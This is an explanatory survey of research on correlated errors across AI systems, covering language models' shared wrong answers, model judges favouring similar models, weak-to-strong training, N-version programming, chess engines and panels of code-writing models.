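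Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of several features, including accuracy and developer, on how often two models make the same mistake. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate was about 74 percent. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points.

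Among the open models on Hugging Face, origin mattered more than accuracy, the reverse of the pattern among the mostly commercial models on HELM. The same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, while sharing a developer added 7 and sharing a base architecture added 8. Models of similar size also made more similar errors. These features explained 61 percent of the variation between pairs on HELM but only 34 percent on Hugging Face.

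In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task closer to everyday use. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as its error. The errors of a typical pair of models had a correlation of about 0.65, and more accurate models again had more similar errors. The effect of sharing a developer was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

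Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. All the simulated employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected everywhere.

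### CAPA, a measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency so that it distinguishes between wrong answers and takes account of how confident each model is. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the familiar form

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

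To find the observed agreement, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over all questions. The expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (k − 1), as in Kim's chance rate.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions, each giving a probability of 1 to the option it chooses. Each model is right on 700, with both right on 550 and both wrong on 150. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52.

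| Same wrong answer, out of 150 | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Error consistency cannot tell these cases apart, while CAPA more than doubles between the first and the last.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, confidence alone can make models look more alike. If two identical models give each option a probability of 0.5 on every two-option question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.5, so their CAPA is 0, whereas two identical and fully confident models would score 1. Goel and colleagues report that their main trends also appear with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of them.

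### Models that grade and teach other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether such judges favour models similar to themselves. They had nine judges, given no answer key, mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. They calculated each model's similarity to each judge from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

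All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51 percent, against 41 percent for the small Qwen model).

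Shared errors can produce this favouritism without any preference for a familiar style. In Kim and colleagues' test, a judge counts an answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 percent of questions and the other model is right on 60 percent, including 5 percent that the judge gets wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on another 12 percent, the judge scores the other model at 60 − 5 + 12 = 67 percent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

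Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger student model learns from the answers of a smaller supervisor model and can outperform it. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Before the students were trained, they averaged 75.1 percent accuracy. The supervisors averaged 79.2 percent, higher than the students because they had already been trained on each task. After training, the students averaged 82.5 percent.

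Student models improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Differences in accuracy explained most of this, since the correlation shrank to −0.35 when the accuracy gap was held fixed. To find out what the students had learned, the researchers also trained versions of them directly on correct answers. On test questions that these versions got wrong but the supervisor got right, the students taught by the supervisor still answered 42 percent correctly. They had apparently acquired some of the supervisor's knowledge, which a supervisor with the same strengths as theirs could not have taught them.

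### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band, so that adapted copies of one company's model would not distort the result. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. This trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

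This agrees with Kim's regression but fits poorly with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that a growing share of larger models' remaining error is specific to each model. However, they measured how well models predict text, whereas exam questions have fixed options and answer keys that may contain mistakes. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the trend. Finding it would require controlled training of the kind described earlier.

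### Forecasts and real events

Answer keys are less of a problem when the right answer is a recorded event. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had since been settled. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77. Some of the outcomes might have appeared in the models' training text, but the correlation was still 0.78 after the 154 most suspicious questions were removed.

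The study compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is too strong, because the models' errors are calculated from the same outcomes, which makes them correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who said 50 percent every time would have perfectly correlated errors. If half the events happened and two forecasters chose unrelated random numbers around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8.

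Two other results are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The crowd of human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so the models could probably have avoided part of their error.

Some of the models' bias may come from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on the site overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of question as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated by about 25 points. Five topics is a very small sample, and the human figure for technology is based on only 16 questions. If models learn such biases from human writing, models that different developers train separately on similar text could all have them.

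### The dispute over the baseline

The two models in the CAPA example were both wrong on 150 questions, compared with the 90 expected if their errors were independent. The excess could arise simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and each model gets 95 percent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45 percent right. Even with independent errors within each half, both models would be wrong on about 152 questions. Neither CAPA nor error consistency adjusts for differences in difficulty.

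In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) base a general objection on this. (Garg also worked on Kim's study.) They argue that models can only agree "too much" relative to some baseline, and that the researcher has to choose the baseline, the models and the questions. To show how much these choices matter, they reanalysed the two collections Kim used, with 451 Hugging Face models instead of 349.

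Their baseline comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. The probability that a model gets an item right is

Φ(a · θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for tempting wrong options. After fitting these values, they calculated how far the models' remaining errors were still correlated.

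When all items were assigned the same difficulty, the remaining correlations were high, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary, the correlations fell sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. A researcher using a baseline with varying difficulty on HELM could conclude that the models have no unusual tendency to fail together.

Jo and colleagues then kept the same baseline but varied which models they analysed. When they included only OpenAI's models, almost no excess correlation remained, although these models presumably share much of their design and data. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as other companies' models were added. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' mistakes. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the affected questions are classified as hard, and the shared mistakes are attributed to difficulty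 instead of counting as excess correlation.

The researchers found the same effect in a simpler task, predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty random forests, which combine many decision trees, seemed unrelated until the researchers added logistic regressions and small neural networks to the analysis.

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They therefore recommend choosing the baseline for theoretical reasons, checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices, and investigating when it doesn't. When they did this, they got different results for the two collections. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that matched the models' origins, such as shared developers or model families, better than their skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as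 evidence of some real monoculture. The HELM models differed mainly in overall ability, and the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

A few models can also create misleading patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the same letters when the options were reordered, and it depended mainly on one very small Llama model.

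The objection is a good reason to doubt any single figure for excess agreement, but less of a reason to think that shared mistakes are harmless. If every Go program misjudges a ring, an analysis based only on those programs would label ring positions as hard, although a beginner can often see the danger. Using people to measure difficulty, as Geirhos and colleagues did for images, would avoid this circularity. Someone who relies on a second model to catch an error gains nothing when both are wrong in the same way, whatever the reason.

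### Models from 2026

Most of the models in these studies date from early 2025 or before. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to choose the better of two responses, so when two models were wrong on the same question, they had made the same choice. Error correlation here is the ordinary correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers. RewardBench is a general test of such choices, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

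| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | Error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three leading models from different companies had the most similar errors. On RewardBench, they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Sharing a developer hardly mattered, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three models were only slightly more accurate than the small models, but their errors were still much more alike, so accuracy alone does not explain the pattern.

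Hossain and colleagues also tried to correct for difficulty. The average correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety test. The correction does not fully answer Jo's objection, because they measured difficulty by how the small models did. On RewardBench, the small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, so they are a poor guide to what is hard for the leading models.

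Wrong labels could also make accurate models seem to share mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges slightly more than 3 percent of the pairs. Each judge would then appear to be wrong on about 8 percent of pairs, as the three leading models did, and their error correlation would be about 0.56. When Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random, the correlation among small models hardly changed, but those models make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels have little effect. Experts could settle this by re-examining the pairs that all three leading models got "wrong". The same check would help test Kim's and Goel's finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

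On the safety test, the leading models may agree with each other but not with the labellers about which response is safer. That would be a similarity between the models, but not necessarily a shared mistake.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines the effect of choosing models from different families more closely. The study tested 15 open models on true and false claims, mostly using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal signals. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another classifier it rose slightly.

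The reason is that this share depends on the models' error rates as well as the correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each answer 20 percent of questions incorrectly, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from about 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Choosing the second model from another family could offset that reduction if it makes slightly more mistakes.

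Differences in how models write may also help predict which ones fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers. To estimate how much structure two models' answers to everyday prompts shared, they measured how much shorter the answers became when a program compressed them together, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation between difference in structure and shared errors was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning.

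The study uses the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer by chance, so the estimate accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. However, agreement on a wrong answer common to all the models would also count as chance. The study is therefore better at finding unusually similar pairs than at measuring how similar the whole group is.

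### Poems, reviews and other open-ended answers

Many requests have no correct answer, so researchers measure the variety of responses to them instead of errors. A single model may repeat itself, or different models may give similar responses. A model can repeat itself without resembling the others, for example if each model usually gives one answer but no two models give the same one.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, studied repetition within a model by comparing its output with human writing that was probably in its training data. They took ten human reviews of each of 742 books and had several models write up to ten of their own. A program scored each review as positive or negative. The table shows how many books had almost all positive reviews, with an average score above 0.95 out of 1.

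| Source of reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before tuning | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, tuned on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, tuned on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat both started from Llama 2, so most of the narrowing happened in the tuning that turned it into a chatbot. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as various named people reduced its figure to 58.1 percent. The researchers also found less variety in the models' computer programs, but these were correct more than twice as often as people's, so the narrower range may partly reflect better work. Since all the models favoured positive reviews, tuning may have made them more alike as well as more repetitive, but the study did not set out to measure that.

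In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar responses were within a single model and between different models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They used another program to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical responses score 1. The average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, scored 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases in advertisements for phone cases.

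For comparison, responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They looked at pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and the other as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained.

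Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 responses from 15 recent models, and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 responses from 43 of the models in Jiang's collection. The models clearly tend to make the same comparison, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

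The models can produce other ideas when asked. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent when the models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The diversity of the same models' responses therefore depends partly on how the request is worded.

### The missing hand-written models

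These studies cannot show whether learning reduced diversity, because all the language models in them learned from data. They can compare more and less accurate models, or models from the same and different developers, but they include no hand-written systems. Rival hand-written systems might have shared just as many mistakes, for example because their programmers relied on the same textbooks or copied each other's rules, as some chess programmers did.

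The rise in similarity with accuracy doesn't show whether learned methods make systems more alike, because the weaker and stronger models being compared are all learned. The stronger ones may also share more training text. People are a useful baseline for book reviews and forecasts, but they are a poor substitute for hand-written programs because each person has learned from different experiences.

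Nobody has hand-written a program that can answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, so a direct comparison between learned and hand-written programs would need a narrower task. Jo's income data would be suitable. Several people could independently write rules that predict a person's income from age, education and occupation, while others trained models on separate samples of the data. Researchers could then match the rules and the models for accuracy, test them on the same people, and see whether the models shared more of their errors than the rules did.

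## When a second system catches the first one's errors

Suppose three systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1³ of the questions, or 0.1 percent, and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8 percent of questions, almost three quarters fewer than a single system.

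Now suppose half of each system's errors fall on the same 5 percent of questions. All three systems are wrong on those, so the vote always fails. On the other 95 percent, each system has an error rate of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent, and by the same calculation the vote fails 0.8 percent of the time. Overall, the vote fails on 5 + 0.95 × 0.8, or about 5.8 percent of questions. Each system is as accurate as before, but voting now removes less than half of the errors.

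Overlap is even more harmful when one system checks another and flags every disagreement. If errors are independent, the checker is right on 90 percent of the questions the other system gets wrong, so it catches 90 percent of the errors. With the overlap, it catches none of the shared errors and about 95 percent of the rest, or 47 percent of all errors.

### Why separately made systems fail on the same inputs

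Errors can overlap even if the developers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). In their model, programs are picked at random from all those that developers might write for a task, and θ(x) is the chance that a randomly picked program fails on input x. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, who later measured θ in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, call it the difficulty function.

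Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the rate for independent failures. A variance is never negative, so the programs fail together at least that often, and more often unless every input is equally hard. In the example above, θ is 1 on 5 percent of questions and about 0.053 on the rest. Two systems are then both wrong on about 5.3 percent of questions instead of 1 percent. Neither developer influenced the other, but one system's failure is a sign that the question was hard.

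Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs made by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are equally many inputs of two types. Method A fails on 2 percent of one type and 18 percent of the other, and method B does the reverse. Two programs made by method A both fail on 1.64 percent of inputs, while one program from each method both fail on only 0.36 percent, which is less than the 1 percent expected if failures were independent. Using a different method for the checker therefore helps only to the extent that it changes which inputs are hard.

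### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Some software engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail almost independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

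Knight and Leveson tested this hope with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides, from fifteen conditions, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the tests differed between programs so that the screening wouldn't remove common mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

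Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

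About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong results in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. Programs written entirely by hand can therefore fail on the same inputs.

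Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected to the result. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had found few identical ones. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults instead of measuring how often programs failed together, which can also happen when different faults cause failures on the same input. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but it is hard to attribute a second rejection to careless students.

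A stronger objection is that Knight and Leveson counted any failure by a majority of the programs, even though a majority vote gives a wrong output only if most of them produce the same wrong output. They replied that a system which produces no usable answer has also failed. The right definition of failure depends on the use, since a missile defence system has to reach a decision, while on the A310 it was enough to detect that something was wrong.

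Voting still reduced failures, even by Knight and Leveson's figures. According to the table in their reply, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million and a vote of three on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded that separately designed versions clearly improve reliability, but that researchers disagreed about how much.

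### The same specification, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five AI coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents used 23 language models and wrote in Pascal, Python or Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the screening. The table compares these 48 programs with the students' programs. The voting figures are averages over all possible groups of three programs.

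| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | About 126 | 115 |
| Failures per million, single program | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million, vote of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students' and had fewer joint failures, but votes among them failed more often. This is because the count of joint failures includes a test once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. No more than eight of the students' programs failed on any one test. About 18 of the agents' 48 programs seem to have failed on the same 400 or so tests, so a random group of three often contained two of them.

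Most of those failures came from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them can be very large, while the smallest enclosing circle is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. The students' mistakes were more varied than the agents', and each was shared by a few programs.

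This rare comparison of human programmers and learned systems on the same task suggests that the learned systems were more alike in the way that matters for voting. But it covers only one small task. The researchers also used different reference programs and generated their tests separately, and in each group a single bad program accounts for about half of all failures.

### Different errors in chess

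For chess endgames with up to seven pieces, programmers have calculated the result of perfect play from every position, so mistakes can be identified with certainty. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller used these solutions to test Stockfish 15.1 and a 2022–23 version of Leela on positions with three to five pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In the main test, the engines relied on their networks without searching ahead.

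| Position | Stockfish mistakes (%) | Leela mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All winning positions | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| All drawn positions | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| Rook against rook, winning | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Queen and bishop against pawn, winning | 0.40 | 1.14 |
| Queen and rook against pawn, drawn | 0.54 | 3.44 |

The totals are similar, but the engines had trouble with different endgames. Sadmine and colleagues do not report how many positions both engines got wrong, but their counts limit the possible overlap. In winning positions with rook against rook, Stockfish made 12,759 mistakes and Leela 1,839. Even if Stockfish also got wrong every position that Leela did, Leela played correctly in at least 10,920, or 86 percent, of the positions where Stockfish made a mistake.

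The same calculation for every type of endgame shows that Leela was right on at least a third of all Stockfish's mistakes, and Stockfish was right on at least 17 percent of Leela's. The true shares could be much higher. Stockfish's developers were already training its networks on Leela's data by then, so learning from Leela's scores did not give Stockfish all of Leela's mistakes.

These figures are weak evidence of how the engines perform at full strength. The researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, far below what it can reach, and both engines made far fewer mistakes when they could examine up to 400 positions. A second engine is also unnecessary for these endgames, because looking up the solution catches every mistake either engine makes.

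### A team of AlphaZero players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to create useful differences by training ten AlphaZero players inside a single network. An input label set which player the network acted as. Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also earned a reward for reaching positions in which the pieces stood on different squares from those of the most similar teammate. This reward shrank to zero once a player was different enough, so the players did not lose too much strength.

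The players played differently. For example, one tended to develop its bishop on the edge of the kingside, and another castled later than the rest. On difficult puzzles, each player ran its own search and proposed a move, and the program then had to choose a player without access to the solution.

The simplest rule is to choose the player with the highest expected result, but that favours the most over-optimistic player. Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a more cautious rule. It shortlists players whose expected results are close to the highest, with a wider margin when the searches are uncertain, and picks the least optimistic of them. The table gives the results for the fully trained team.

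| Puzzle set | Gain over player 0 from the rule (percentage points) | Further gain if someone knew which player was right |
|---|---|---|
| STS, about 1,000 puzzles | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Challenge, 15 puzzles | 0 | 11.1 |
| Penrose, 53 puzzles | −0.6 | 4.4 |
| Hard Talkchess, 200 puzzles | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Lichess, about 500 puzzles | 1.7 | 2.5 |

In every set, the team found more solutions than the rule could pick out. A majority vote would probably lose many of them too, since it would discard any solution that only one player found. Plaskett's problem suggests that in some cases it would be better to have one system check another's suggestion. Leela found the mate quickly once the researchers had played the first move for it, so it could have confirmed that move if Stockfish had suggested it, even though Leela would not have chosen the move itself.

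A team of ten players also runs ten searches, and more searching alone solves more puzzles. To separate this effect from that of the differences between players, Zahavy and colleagues let player 0 repeat its search with different random choices, as many times as the team had players. They used the Lichess puzzles and a smaller, more quickly trained team. The varied team solved more puzzles at every team size and search length they tried. The differences between players therefore helped beyond the added computation, at least when that computation went into repeated searches. A single uninterrupted search ten times as long would be a harder comparison to beat.

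In matches from 74 openings, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. Choosing a suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points. This choice depended on each player's results in other games from the same opening, so the method requires a record of such games.

Better training can achieve far more than variety when developers know where a system is weak. The Penrose puzzles include blocked positions in which one side has a large material advantage but cannot win. A small version of AlphaZero solved about 4 percent of them. When it could start its training games from those positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96 percent. When the researchers kept some of the positions out of training, it solved 88 percent of those. Even with the right player chosen every time, the small varied team's solve rate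 was only about 13 percentage points higher than that of its player 0.

### When everyone uses the best ranking

A shared system can also do harm when nobody uses it to check another system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking.

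If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the two applicants it ranks highest. If it mistakenly ranks a poor applicant second, the firm that chooses later hires that applicant. A firm with its own ranking would reassess everyone who is left.

A small calculation shows how this can outweigh the algorithm's better accuracy. Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Errors in each ranking are random and follow the Mallows model, which multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for every pair of applicants in the wrong order. The factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm's, so a firm puts the best applicant first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The table shows how much a firm's new employee is worth on average.

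| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had kept their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy in this model, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off.

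The loss in the example is under half a percent. Another case in the paper has a loss of about 4 percent, and the loss can be much larger if some applicants would cost a firm more than they are worth. But if the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms are better off sharing it. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking mistakes, sharing a ranking has no effect. The theorem therefore shows that a better shared system can make everyone worse off, but not that it usually does.

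### Several models from one dataset

If relying on a single shared model is risky, developers could train several on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this reduces the chance that every model is wrong about the same person. It depends on whether the mistakes come from the data or from random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

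Suppose a group of well-qualified applicants makes up 0.1 percent of the population, and a bank trains its models on data from 1,000 randomly chosen people. The chance that the data contain nobody from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the group, so ten models may all reject its members, just as one might. Training more models on the same data doesn't help, but collecting more data does. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to about 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this need for more data.

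Retraining does help if the mistakes depend mostly on the random choices made in training. The proof uses a property called replicability. A training procedure is replicable if, given the same random choices but two separate datasets, it almost always makes the same prediction. Most mistakes then depend on the random choices rather than the particular dataset, so a model retrained with new random choices may be right where the first was wrong.

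In numbers, let q be the chance that one trained model is wrong about a certain person, and ρ the chance that models trained on two datasets with the same random choices disagree about that person. If q is below one half, then for most datasets the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 0.3^k, or 2.7 percent for three models, and it holds for at least 90 percent of datasets. Training three models on separate datasets would reduce this to 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, but would require three times as much data. Replicable procedures usually need a lot of data too, so Cohen and colleagues consider separate datasets more practical unless developers need replicability for another reason.

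The weakness of Go programs in ring positions could come from missing training data, since large, vulnerable rings rarely come up in games. A second program with the same gap in its training data would offer little protection against the attack.

### Panels of language models

Many developers now combine the answers of several language models, and choosing models from different companies looks like an easy way to get independent errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this by having twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. They kept the solutions that passed three basic tests and simulated votes among three or five of them.

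They measured reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a vote, passed every test. They also calculated each vote's gain in reliability as a share of the gain it would have had if the programs failed independently. Single programs averaged a reliability of 0.88.

| Vote of five programs | Reliability | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.94 | 0.24 |
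| From two or more models | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made voting more useful, but the unmixed groups were more reliable, probably because more of them came from strong models, which wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests. Five attempts by one strong model can therefore beat a mixed group that includes weaker models, even though the five attempts share more mistakes.

The overlap in failures also depended on which models were paired. It was smallest between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and largest between pairs of weaker models. Unlike the exam-question studies in the previous section, this study found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional hardly changed the overlap. The researchers examined the faults by hand and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying mistake,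 so the differences in test results overstated how varied the mistakes were.

Ron and colleagues' experiment gave similar results. Of the pairs of failing programs written by the same coding agent, 65 percent failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55 percent of pairs written by different agents. But none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening failed any of a million tests. Anyone who had known this beforehand would have done better to use a single Codex program than a vote among three programs chosen at random.

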